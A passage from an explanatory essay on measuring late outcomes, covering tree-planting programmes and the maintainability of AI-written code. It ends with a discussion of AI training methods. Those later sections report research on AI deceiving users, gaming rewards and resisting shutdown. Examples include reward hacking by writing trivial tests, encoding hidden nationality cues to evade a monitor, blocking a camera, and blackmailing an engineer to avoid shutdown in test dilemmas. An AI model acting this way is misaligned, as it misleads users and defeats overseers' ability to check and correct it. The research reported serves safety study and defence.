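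This doesn't prove that local control made the trees grow. Villagers may keep managing a forest because it is doing well and lose interest in one that is failing. The people interviewed also had to remember who had chosen a site many years earlier, and they already knew how it had turned out. Fischer and colleagues call their result an association, and they don't think a project can simply add lasting local control, since it developed under many different programmes, a few of which had never planned for local participation. Still, the result is a good reason for a planting agency to find out whether villagers want a plantation before it chooses the site.

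In *Predicting wasteful spending in tree planting programs in Indian Himalaya*, Rana, Fleischman and colleagues (2022) tried to forecast how new plantations would fare instead of waiting decades to measure them. They trained a computer model on 16,674 parcels of forest in Himachal Pradesh, some of which had lost tree cover between 2003 and 2015, and used it to predict losses at 2,024 plantations made between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that more than half of the state's planting budget was wasted. They based this judgment on where the trees were planted and how poorly the plantings were designed, before anyone could measure the results. Such a forecast could help officials reject a bad site, but somebody would still have to return later to check whether it was right.

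### A national programme that planned a late check

India's Green India Mission planned to measure its late results by satellite. In 2014 the government approved a target of 2.8 million hectares by 2018, half to improve existing forest and half to increase forest cover. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Green India Mission* (2026) reports that by March 2025 the states had reached only about 34,000 of the 1.4 million hectares meant for new cover, a shortfall of 97.6%.

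In the audit, this figure is the area that the states say they treated, so it measures output rather than new forest. But the auditor's own press release, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Audit Report on Green India Mission Tabled* (2026), describes it as an area where "an increase in forest cover was observed". The ministry blames the shortfall on a lack of money, which must explain a good part of it. The Mission received 11.5 billion rupees in ten years, less than half of the 24 billion that the government had planned to provide in the first four.

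To assess the outcome, the auditors chose 170 sites that the Mission had treated in nine states between 2016–17 and 2019–20. They left out later plantings because the trees would have been too small to show up in satellite images. The Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore laid the official site maps over images from 2016 to 2024, covering the years before, during and after the work.

| Result | Sites |
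|---|---|
| Map had no proper boundary | 8 |
| Site had already been treated in an earlier year | 9 |
| Tree cover changed in a way the analysts attributed to the Mission | 46 |
| No such change | 107 |
| Total | 170 |

Even at the 46 better sites, the change covered only 179 hectares, or 9.9% of the 1,807 hectares that the analysts could examine. On those 179 hectares, continuous tree cover more than doubled, from 26 to 64 hectares.

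The auditors say that the states made false claims about the other sites, but the satellite images alone can't establish that. When the auditors visited six of the 107 sites, all in the state of Uttarakhand, they found plants averaging between one and two and a half feet tall, six years after the recorded planting. Many stood beneath older trees, where a satellite would have missed them, and some were recent replacements. At three of the six, the forest department showed the auditors a different place from the one on the official map, so the analysts had examined the wrong ground. Such short plants are a poor result after six years, but that is different from no planting at all. The method could also have overstated the results at the 46 better sites, because the analysts compared each site with its own past rather than with unplanted land nearby.

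One forest officer in Uttarakhand told the auditors that the plantations had done well until his department stopped maintaining them and handed them to village councils. In Kangra, plantations under lasting local control did better than others, but villagers there had helped choose the site or the species. A council that receives a plantation it never asked for and no money to maintain it may have little reason to continue the work.

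The Mission's directorate promised in August 2017 to carry out its own satellite check. By May 2024 it had not done so, and it told the auditors that the job belonged to the Forest Survey of India. The guidelines also required detailed studies of soil, water and biodiversity in a few pilot areas, but 12 of the 16 states and territories did none. Punjab said it lacked the money.

### More trees and less native forest in Chile

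A comparison can also reveal harm that a rising total can hide. Under Decree Law 701, Chile's government paid 75% of the cost of planting trees and helped with the upkeep, according to the Stanford Woods Institute's *Poorly Designed Tree-Planting Campaigns Could Do More Harm Than Good*. The law barred landowners from using the subsidy on already forested land, but officials enforced the ban weakly. In some places, the government ended up paying people to replace native forest with profitable plantations.

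Heilmayr, Echeverría and Lambin (2020), in *Impacts of Chilean forest subsidies on forest cover, carbon and biodiversity*, estimated what would have happened across the whole country without the subsidy. They built a statistical model of how land use changed between 1986 and 2011 and ran it with and without the subsidy. In a third simulation, described by Stanford University (2020), landowners received the subsidy but the government fully enforced the limits on converting native forest.

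The subsidy increased tree cover but reduced native forest. It probably reduced biodiversity too, and the trees held no more carbon in total than they would have without the subsidy. Heilmayr and colleagues conclude that carefully enforced safeguards can improve both carbon and biodiversity results.

A simulated comparison is only as accurate as the model's prediction of what landowners would have done without the money, and nobody can check that prediction against a real place. But the alternatives would have been worse. An official who looked only at the area under trees would have called the subsidy a success. One who compared the area of native forest in 1986 and 2011 would have blamed the subsidy for every hectare lost, including those that landowners would have cleared anyway.

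### Comparing with old forest and with unplanted land

Ecologists often compare a planted site with old forest nearby. This shows how far the site still has to go, but not how much of its recovery is due to planting.

In 2003, researchers at Xishuangbanna Tropical Botanical Garden planted clusters of native trees along 12 kilometres of damaged riverside in southwest China. Each cluster had 12 species, three of them figs. The researchers weeded and watered for two years, then left the trees to spread. By 2023, forest cover was up 36%, according to the Hindustan Times' *In 2003, China planted native tree patches along a degraded riverbank* (2026). *Planting of Small Tree Patches Restores Tropical Riparian Corridors in China* (Dai, 2026) reports that tree diversity and biomass had reached 19–30% of the levels in a nearby rainforest. Sun-loving pioneer species, which are the first to colonise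 open ground, made up more than 75% of the restored community, whereas shade-tolerant species made up 80% of the rainforest.

Two years of care produced a growing forest of native trees, which is more than many of the plantations in India achieved. But the researchers compared the planted clusters only with the old forest and with land where trees had spread from the clusters. Without a similar unplanted stretch of river, it's hard to say how much the planting contributed. Planting made a large difference if an unplanted bank would have reached 5% of the rainforest's biomass by 2023, but very little if it would have reached 20%.

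Researchers in Costa Rica kept unplanted land for comparison from the start. Between 2004 and 2006 they marked out three quarter-hectare plots at each of 10 sites. They planted one plot throughout, planted another in patches, and left the third to regrow. *Active restoration increases tree species richness and recruitment of large‐seeded taxa* reports a census of more than 80,000 plants, taken 16 to 18 years later. The planted plots had more tree species than the unplanted ones, and species with large seeds established themselves better there. Since the three plots at each site share a climate and surroundings, the difference is much better evidence for planting than the Chinese result. But these were small, closely studied plots in one part of one country, and a national programme would probably struggle to match their results.

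### What happens to AI-written code after delivery

When experienced programmers reject AI-written code on delivery, they are partly predicting how hard it will be to change later. A few researchers have measured that difficulty more directly by having someone change the code.

*Echoes of AI* (2025), by Markus Borg and colleagues, reports an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned the finished code to new participants, who developed it further without AI. The assistant cut the median time for the first phase by 30.7%. In the second phase, developers who inherited AI-assisted code were slightly faster than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

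The result is mildly reassuring, and random assignment makes the comparison fair. But an experiment of this size could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. It also tested people who wrote code with AI help, whereas many companies now let agents write most of it, and each program went through only one further round of development.

Two benchmarks from 2026 follow agents through many rounds. In one, *SlopCodeBench*, an agent writes a program and then has to extend its own code to meet one new requirement after another. The 20 problems have 93 stages in all, and none of the 11 models tested completed any problem from beginning to end. The code became more repetitive or padded in about 90% of runs, and in 80% a growing share of its complexity was concentrated in a few overgrown functions. Human open-source projects tracked over time showed no such steady decline. Agents told to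 write cleaner code started with better code, but it still got worse with each stage.

*SWE-CI* has 100 tasks drawn from the histories of real software projects, each covering an average of 233 days of development and 71 successive changes. An agent has to bring the older version of the code up to the standard of the newer one over many rounds, without breaking what already works. Most models broke something in more than three quarters of the tasks.

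Models have improved a good deal since early 2026, so these failure rates are probably out of date. The time span is a more lasting limitation. The human developers took 233 days, but an agent goes through the same history in a single test, with no customers, staff changes or new laws along the way. Untidy code is also only an early indicator, since nobody has shown how much a given amount of repetition costs a company in the third year. The human projects in *SlopCodeBench* addressed different problems, so they are a rough comparison at best.

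### Arranging the late check before work begins

A client should name the person or organisation responsible for the late check before the work starts, since two Indian agencies could each leave it to the other for years. The client should also set aside money for the check that the planting team can't spend, because a check funded from the same yearly budget as planting will usually go unfunded. Fixing the date in advance stops anyone from choosing a year that happens to look good. For trees, the date should be late enough for the canopy to show.

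The starting state is easy to record before planting but very hard to reconstruct later. Somebody should walk the boundary, because maps drawn in an office may be wrong. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India walked the edges of 14 sites in Uttarakhand and found that only 67 of the reported 105 hectares had been treated. The record should also list earlier plantings. In one forest compartment in Madhya Pradesh, officials reported planting 135 hectares in 2022, but other schemes had already planted 75 of those hectares, some as early as 2011. Someone using a later satellite image could credit the new programme with trees that were eleven years old when it began.

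A large programme can often get its comparison case almost free, because it can't plant everywhere at once. Suppose an agency has 100 suitable sites and money for 60. If it draws the 60 by lot, the other 40 show what would have happened anyway, and the lottery prevents foresters from keeping the best land for planting. The margin of error for the estimated effect, at 95% confidence, is roughly

margin = 1.96 × s × √(1/a + 1/b)

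where a is the number of planted sites, b is the number of unplanted ones, and s is the standard deviation of the change in canopy, a measure of how much sites differ from one another. If s is 15 percentage points, the margin with 60 planted sites and 40 unplanted is 6 points. With 90 and 10, it is nearly 10 points. An agency that expected a gain of only 5 points would need about four times as many sites in each group as in the 60–40 split, which would bring the margin down to 3.

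Comparison sites can mislead if planting affects them too. When foresters fence a hillside, herders may move their goats to the next one. If the goats then destroy trees at the comparison site, planting will look more effective than it was. The agency can choose comparison sites farther away, though they may differ in soil or rainfall. It should also leave a site out of the lottery if delay could do serious harm, as on a slope that might slide onto a village. If an agency has to plant every site eventually, it can at least draw lots for the order, which would make an event study like the one in Kangra more reliable.

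In the invented billing example, the agent has rewritten all 36 modules, but the company picks 12 at random and keeps their old versions running until month 36. Before switching the other 24, it records how many hours a typical change takes in each module and how many faults each produces. It also sets aside the fee for an outside programmer to repeat the measurements at month 36. Suppose that changes took 8 hours on average in both groups at the start. By month 36 they take 5.6 hours in the new modules, and 6.8 in the old ones because the programmers' own coding tools have improved. The company has reached its goal of 30% fewer hours, but half of the saving would have come without the move. If the saving varies between modules with a standard deviation of 1.5 hours, the 1.2-hour difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 1 hour, so the move probably helped but the company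 can't say by how much. Keeping the old modules also makes extra work, since programmers have to maintain connections between two languages, and this may slow changes in both groups. If a security flaw forces the company to move one of the 12 early, it still counts that module with the old group, because otherwise that group would include only modules that had given no trouble.

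## Making the late result count in payment and in training

Clients usually pay for the work in full before they measure the late result. The measurement can still improve the next project, but it gives nobody a reason to look after the current one. A client can change that by holding back part of the payment and making it depend on the result. AI developers can't delay a model's reward in the same way, because the model needs its scores during training and the result may take years.

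### Paying for each living tree in Malawi

Farmers in Ntchisi, a district of central Malawi, each planted 50 seedlings on half an acre of their own land, under a contract that paid them for every tree still alive. Jack (2013), in *Private Information and the Allocation of Land Use Subsidies in Malawi*, reports that the trees were counted after six months and after one, two and three years. A farmer who kept all 50 alive throughout would earn 12,000 kwacha, about $86, half in the first year and a quarter in each of the next two.

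The experiment compared two ways of choosing the farmers. Jack randomly divided 433 households into two groups. The 228 in the first group bid in an auction by writing down the lowest payment they would accept. The lowest bidders won, and all received the same payment, set by the first bid that the budget could not cover. A household therefore gained nothing by asking for more than it needed. The 205 households in the second group were offered that same payment, and a lottery picked the winners from those who accepted. The auction produced 85 contracts and the lottery 91.

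After three years, the auction winners had about 21 of their 50 trees alive and the lottery winners about 16. Counting all its costs, the organisation that ran the programme spent $8.44 per living tree under the auction and about $10.95 under the lottery. The evidence is moderate, since the average difference over the four counts was 3.9 trees, with a p-value of about 0.10. But it suggests that farmers know more than a planting agency does about some of what affects their own chances of keeping trees alive, and that asking them to name a price reveals some of that knowledge.

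Simply offering the contract screened out almost no one. All but one of the 205 households in the lottery group accepted the price, while only 37% of those in the auction had bid low enough to win a contract at that price. Jack writes that standard theory can't explain so large a gap. A client that treats signatures as a sign of commitment may be badly misled.

About 24% of the contract holders quit during the three years, at similar rates in both groups, and Jack counted their trees as dead. The average number of living trees in the lottery group fell from roughly 39 at the first count to 16 at the last, so paying for survival did not by itself keep most of the trees alive. It may still have done better than paying for planting, but Jack's experiment had no such comparison because every contract paid by survival.

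The payments also stopped long before most of the benefit arrived. By Jack's estimate, each tree had stored carbon worth about $0.26 after three years and would have stored $19.70 worth after 20 to 25. A farmer who cut the trees down in year four would have kept all the money. J-PAL's *Improving the Allocation of Land Use Subsidies Through Self-Selection in Malawi*, a summary by a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, adds that choosing farmers by auction limited increases in land clearing and labour shortages, side effects that a count of living trees would not show.

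### A reward for 35 survivors in Zambia

Oliva, Jack and three colleagues tried a different reward in Zambia, described in *Technology Adoption under Uncertainty* (2020). They offered 1,314 cotton farmers a package of 50 seedlings of *Faidherbia albida*, a tree that fertilises the soil around it but takes seven to ten years to deliver the full benefit. The full price was 12,000 Zambian kwacha, about $2.60 or a day's farm wages, and groups of farmers received subsidies ranging from nothing to the full price. Each farmer also drew a scratch card showing a reward of between zero and 150,000 kwacha (about $30), which the farmer would receive if at least 35 of the 50 trees were alive a year later.

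The experiment separates two incentives, since the subsidy rewarded joining and the card rewarded survival. Innovations for Poverty Action, which helped with the fieldwork, reports that 71% of farmers joined at full price and 97% when the seedlings were free. Of those who joined, 26% in the full-price groups and 22% in the free groups reached 35 trees, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For every 100 farmers offered the package, free seedlings therefore brought in 26 more farmers but raised the number who reached 35 trees by only about three, from about 18 to 21.

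The survival reward had a clearer effect.

| Reward for 35 living trees | Joiners who reached 35 | Joiners with no living trees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 49% |
| Up to 70,000 kwacha | 21% | 40% |
| 70,000 to 150,000 kwacha | 32% | 30% |
| All joiners | 25% | 36% |

Even with the larger rewards, more than two thirds of joiners fell short of 35 trees. Some of the rewards also went to farmers who would have succeeded anyway. Of every 100 joiners offered a large reward, 32 earned it, but about 13 would have reached 35 trees without one. The client therefore pays 32 rewards for 19 extra successes, or about 1.7 rewards for each.

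More than a third of the joiners ended up with nothing, but Oliva and colleagues found little sign that procrastination was to blame. Farmers spent about 2.4 hours on each tree in the first year. At local wages, the time for 35 trees was worth about $26, close to the largest reward on any card, so many of those who gave up were probably right to do so. Some also learned only after joining how burdensome the work would be for them. Two thirds of the households named health problems as their greatest hardship, and almost half had lost livestock to death or theft in the past year. In the researchers' model, news that arrived after the farmers had joined accounts for about 39% of the variation in their profits from the trees.

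The model also estimates that 26% more farmers joined than would have if they had to commit at the start to growing a fixed number of trees. A penalty for quitting would therefore lead fewer farmers to join, although more of the trees would survive among those who did. It would also penalize a farmer who quit because a child fell ill.

A reward with a single threshold has another weakness. The table compares a reward of 100 for 35 trees with a payment of 2 per living tree, both invented.

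| Living trees | Threshold reward | Payment per tree |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 30 |
| 34 | 0 | 68 |
| 35 | 100 | 70 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 |

A farmer with 15 trees left after a drought can't reach 35, so the threshold reward gives her no reason to save them. A farmer with 40 gains nothing by keeping more than 35 alive. Payment per surviving tree gives both of them a reason to keep weeding. The Zambian researchers had good reasons to use a threshold. It is easy to explain, and it made their statistical analysis sharper. A threshold also suits a client for whom a sparse stand is worthless. Otherwise, a client should usually pay per surviving tree, perhaps up to a maximum.

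### Who can afford to wait

A late payment is closer to the outcome, but it is worth less to the person who waits for it. Suppose that careful tending costs an agent c and raises its chance of passing the late check by Δ. The client holds back a payment of R until the check, and the agent values each unit of that payment at δ today. Tending is worth the agent's while only if

R > c / (δ × Δ)

Suppose tending costs 10 and raises the chance of passing from 30% to 80%, so Δ is 0.5. A company that can borrow at 8% a year values a payment due in three years at about 0.79 of its face value. For the Zambian farmers, Oliva and colleagues assumed that a payment due in one year was worth 0.6 of its face value, in line with survey answers and local interest rates. At that rate, a payment due in three years is worth 0.6³, or about 0.22.

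| Who waits | Years until the check | Smallest payment that makes tending worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 3 | 25 |
| Farmer | 1 | 33 |
| Farmer | 3 | 93 |

The farmer would have to leave almost all of the contract payment with the client for three years, which nobody who buys food with the money can do.

Luck raises the figures in the last column. If one year in four brings a drought that kills tended and untended trees alike, Δ drops from 0.5 to 0.375 and every figure rises by a third. Unreliable inspection has the same effect, because an agent gains less from good work if the inspector is often wrong. The formula also assumes that the agent is indifferent to risk, which a poor household is not.

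The Malawian schedule is a sensible compromise for people in this position because it pays for surviving trees but starts paying after six months. A client can go further and pay a daily wage for tending, plus a modest bonus for each tree alive at the end. This ties pay less closely to the outcome, but it is better than stricter terms that only the better-off can accept, particularly if one aim is to reduce poverty.

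### Money held back, bonds and delayed credits

Holding back part of the fee until the result is checked is the simplest way to make a late result count. The client needs no outside institution, but it can't withhold more than the whole fee, and a careless contractor may do damage that costs more than the fee to repair. The contractor also depends on the client to carry out the check, as the Philippine groups found when they waited years for their last 10%.

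With a bond, the agent puts up money or a guarantee before it starts and gets it back if the result is good. The US Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires this of companies that mine coal at the surface. The bond has to be large enough for the regulator to restore the land itself if the company fails to. The regulator can release up to 60% of the bond once the company has refilled and reshaped the ground, but the company remains responsible for the new vegetation for at least five years, or ten in dry regions. That period begins only after the last year of extra seeding, fertilising or irrigation, so a company can't pass the final inspection by watering the plants until then. A bond suits a mining company with assets to pledge, but a village cooperative would probably find no one to guarantee its bond.

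India's Green Credit Programme, which gives companies and others credits for restoring land, recently switched from awarding credits at once to awarding them later. Recipients can use the credits towards their social and environmental obligations. The rules of February 2024 gave one credit for each tree planted, on sites of at least five hectares, according to Mongabay India's *Green credit scheme's methodology doesn't inspire confidence among experts* (2024). Since a notification on 29 August 2025, the programme gives one credit for each surviving tree after five years of restoration, once tree crowns cover 40% of the ground, as The Week's *Govt links green credits for tree plantation to survival canopy cover* (2025) reports. Mongabay India's *Green credit rules tweaked to favour canopy cover, remove trade provision* (2025) adds that holders can no longer sell or transfer the credits.

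The revised rule requires a result instead of a planting total, and the companies that pay for the work can generally afford to wait five years. But it combines two of the problems described above. The canopy condition is a threshold of 40%, so a site that has reached only 15% after a bad drought has little prospect of earning anything, and its sponsor has little reason to continue. And if inspectors don't subtract the cover that was there at the start, the cheapest way to earn credits is to choose land that already has 35%. In Kangra, foresters tended to plant where trees already grew even without such an incentive. Awarding one credit per tree may also favour many thin trees over fewer large ones. No site planted after the change can qualify before August 2030, so nobody will know for years whether the new rule produces better forest than the old one.

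| Device | What the agent risks | Who should use it |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the fee held back | At most the fee | Clients whose agents can wait a year or two for a small share |
| Bond | As much as the repair would cost | Clients of established companies whose mistakes are expensive |
| Credit issued after growth | The whole cost of the work | Governments dealing with sponsors who can finance several years themselves |

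### Judging an AI system by results or by steps

None of these devices works on a model in training, which needs its score immediately. One option is *outcome-based supervision*, in which the grader scores only the result, such as whether the program runs or the proof is correct. This takes little work when a computer can check the result, and it lets a system find methods that its trainers would never have suggested. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo made a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A grader that had scored the move for good sense would have discouraged it. But winning at Go is fully defined, and the result is known the same day. A forest takes years to grow, and there is no full definition of a good one, so a grader that scores "the result" of a planting plan is scoring an early measure.

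With *process-based supervision*, a grader scores each step by whether it looks sound to an overseer. The score is available immediately, shows which step went wrong, and doesn't depend on chance events such as bad weather. Paying a crew for each round of weeding has similar advantages. But both methods can reward good steps that don't produce the intended result, since even flawless weeding won't turn a mudflat into a forest. A system trained with process-based supervision is also limited to steps whose value its overseer can recognize, and it may learn to write steps that only look sound.

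In January 2025, two research teams published methods meant to include later consequences in the score without waiting for them to happen, but the teams give partly opposite advice.

### Letting raters see simulated consequences

Chatbots commonly learn from raters who judge an answer as soon as they have read it, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. A rater who has just received confident advice can't yet know whether it will turn out well. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this rewards a system for making people optimistic. Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, adds a stage before the rating:

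1. The chatbot gives its advice.
2. A simulated user decides what to do.
3. Another model simulates what happens next, for example whether the television that the user bought has the resolution she wanted.
4. The rater sees the consequence and then scores the advice.

The simulation must not take the chatbot's claims as true. If the chatbot says a television has 8K resolution, the simulated purchase must still reveal the television's actual resolution. The simulation may contain mistakes, but if the chatbot's words can't affect those mistakes, the chatbot gains nothing by praising a product.

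The researchers trained small open models to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the price and features of three products, but the customer had to ask the chatbot for them. The researchers scored each purchase by its *true utility*. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 scored 0.8.

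Under ordinary RLHF, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three televisions had it, but the chatbot trained with ordinary RLHF said that two did. The version trained with simulated consequences told the customer that none had it.

Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online for ten shopping scenarios. They asked for one rating right after the decision and another after buyers learned whether the product met their needs. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

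| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at once, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the consequence | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Anyone who judged the two chatbots by immediate satisfaction would have found them equally good, or slightly preferred the worse one.

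The result is strong evidence that the timing of a rating matters, but the task was easy for the method because the "consequence" was a fact in a table, which the simulation could hardly get wrong. Nobody has such a table for a forest in year ten or a billing system in year three, so a simulation of either would be another forecast, with less to support it than a surrogate index built from completed cases. Another large language model did the rating during training, and people tested only the finished chatbots. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

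### Rewarding a forecast of each step's value

Letting raters see consequences creates a different risk when the system can influence how those consequences look. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies *multi-step reward hacking*, where an early step that looks harmless makes it easy to score well on a later step.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it gives an early step credit for everything that follows. At each step it favours the action with the highest value of

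reward now + expected sum of all later rewards

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the second part with an overseer's judgment:

reward now + overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be

The overseer makes the forecast without seeing how things turn out. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful.

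Suppose a system writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests and trivially easy ones are both correct, so both score 0.9. The program then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the easy ones, which scores 0.6 or 1.0. Ordinary training adds the two scores and gets 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for easy ones, so the system learns to write easy tests. MONA leaves the program's score out when it trains the test-writing step. The two kinds of test therefore tie at 0.9, and an overseer who expects thorough tests to be more useful can break the tie in their favor.

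The Google DeepMind researchers ran almost exactly this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests and then poor code that passed them. Its measured score was high, but it did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA version had a lower measured score but did better on the held-back tests, although both versions had received the same feedback on each step. The result held across ten runs.

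In a second experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers made up data in which nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model stopped mentioning nationality but soon scored higher than was possible without that information, because it had begun to encode it in the tone of its summaries. The summary described the debt ratio as very low for a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, but warned about the thin margin for an English applicant with the same figures. When the researchers switched the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply and the MONA model's did not.

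A third experiment used a simple grid on which a program earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Programs that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera's view with one box and score twice. The MONA program pushed in a single box, as intended. With less accurate forecasts, it could still do the task without cheating, but it needed to look a few steps further ahead.

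Farquhar and colleagues then tested whether the overseer could use simulated outcomes instead of forecasts. In the loan task, they had a fixed copy of the model finish each case and based approval on the result. The cheating returned because the model learned to write summaries whose tone steered the copy. They therefore advise against showing overseers the consequences and discuss Liang and colleagues' method as an example of the risk.

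The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the tasks differ. A chatbot's description of a television doesn't change the screen's resolution, so a simulated purchase can expose a false claim. But a loan summary determines the simulated decision. A developer can ask which of these cases a task resembles. Moving a billing system is closer to the loan case, since the agent writes the code, and often the tests and instructions, that any simulated maintainer would depend on.

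MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognises the expected tests and returns the right answers. It also keeps models from learning good strategies that no overseer would foresee, such as AlphaGo's famous move. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommended against using it on the systems of early 2025, when developers could still catch and correct most cheating. Models have become far more capable since then, which weakens that argument, but the published experiments remain small and artificial.

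Neither method puts the real late result into the reward, but a developer can still use that result to train the people or models that make the forecasts. Suppose that overseers approved 200 changes to a program as easy to maintain, and three years later programmers find that 140 were. The developer can study the other 60, teach the overseers what they missed, and train the next model with better forecasts. This works only if the late measure is accurate. If someone has learned to make bad code look easy to maintain, the overseers will learn to approve it.

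### Training that carries over to new situations

Nobody can train a model on the situations it will meet in year three, so its behaviour there has to carry over from other training. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. It then tested which kinds of training carry over best.

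In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on replies in which the model behaved well. They then tried replies that also explained the ethical reasons for the decision. Finally, they trained the model on conversations in which a user, rather than the model, faced a hard choice and Claude gave thoughtful advice. They measured the amount of data in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

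| Additional training | Amount of data | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two rows look equally good on the test, but the researchers also ran an automated audit that covered a wider range of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits, while the model trained to give advice did best overall on an older version of the audit. The same thing happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the imitation dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude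 Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than showing it only the action, and that doing both works best. Their results support this, but the advice data differed from the other data in more than the reasons it gave. Claude had also revised every reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped that revision, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%, so the revision clearly mattered a great deal.

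They also say that these methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. No test followed a model's work for years. It is more certain that once a developer has trained a model on tasks like those in a test, a good score on that test is poor evidence about anything else, just as watering until inspection day made first-year survival a poor guide to canopy. A client should ask a supplier whether its training included tasks like the client's acceptance test, and should keep at least one check that doesn't resemble the training tasks.

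Delaying payment until the results are known can motivate the company that supplies the model, though not the model itself, which has no use for the money. The company decides how to train the model, how closely to supervise it and whether to admit a problem. The client can also use the results to decide how much the agent may do without approval. That limits the damage a bad agent can cause, whether or not it responds to incentives.

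In the invented billing example, the company puts 20% of the supplier's fee into a separate account until the check at month 36. Half of that money depends on faults and half on the hours that a typical change takes. Both halves are graded, so that a near miss still earns something. The supplier gets all of the half for hours if changes take 30% fewer hours than before the move, nothing if they take only 15% fewer, and a proportionate share in between. The measured saving is exactly 30%, which earns the full amount. The company considered paying only for the gap between the new modules and the 12 old ones, but its estimate of that gap is so imprecise that much of the payment would have depended on chance. It uses the gap instead to decide whether to have its other systems moved. For faults, the supplier gets the full amount below 2 per 10,000 invoices and nothing at 4 or more. The new system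 averages 3, so the supplier receives 15 of the 20 percentage points held back. If the company had not carried out the check within six months of the due date, the supplier would have received everything. The agent's permissions depend on the earlier checks. At first it can only propose changes for a programmer to approve. At month 3 the predicted saving is 28%, above the company's 25% pass mark for interim checks, so the agent may make small repairs on its own in modules that don't calculate tax or send invoices. If the check at month 12 also goes well, it may do so in every module. It never gets permission to change the tests, the monitoring or the records that the company will use at month 36. If it fails a check, it goes back one stage. A new version of the model starts again from the beginning, because the earlier checks were of a different system.
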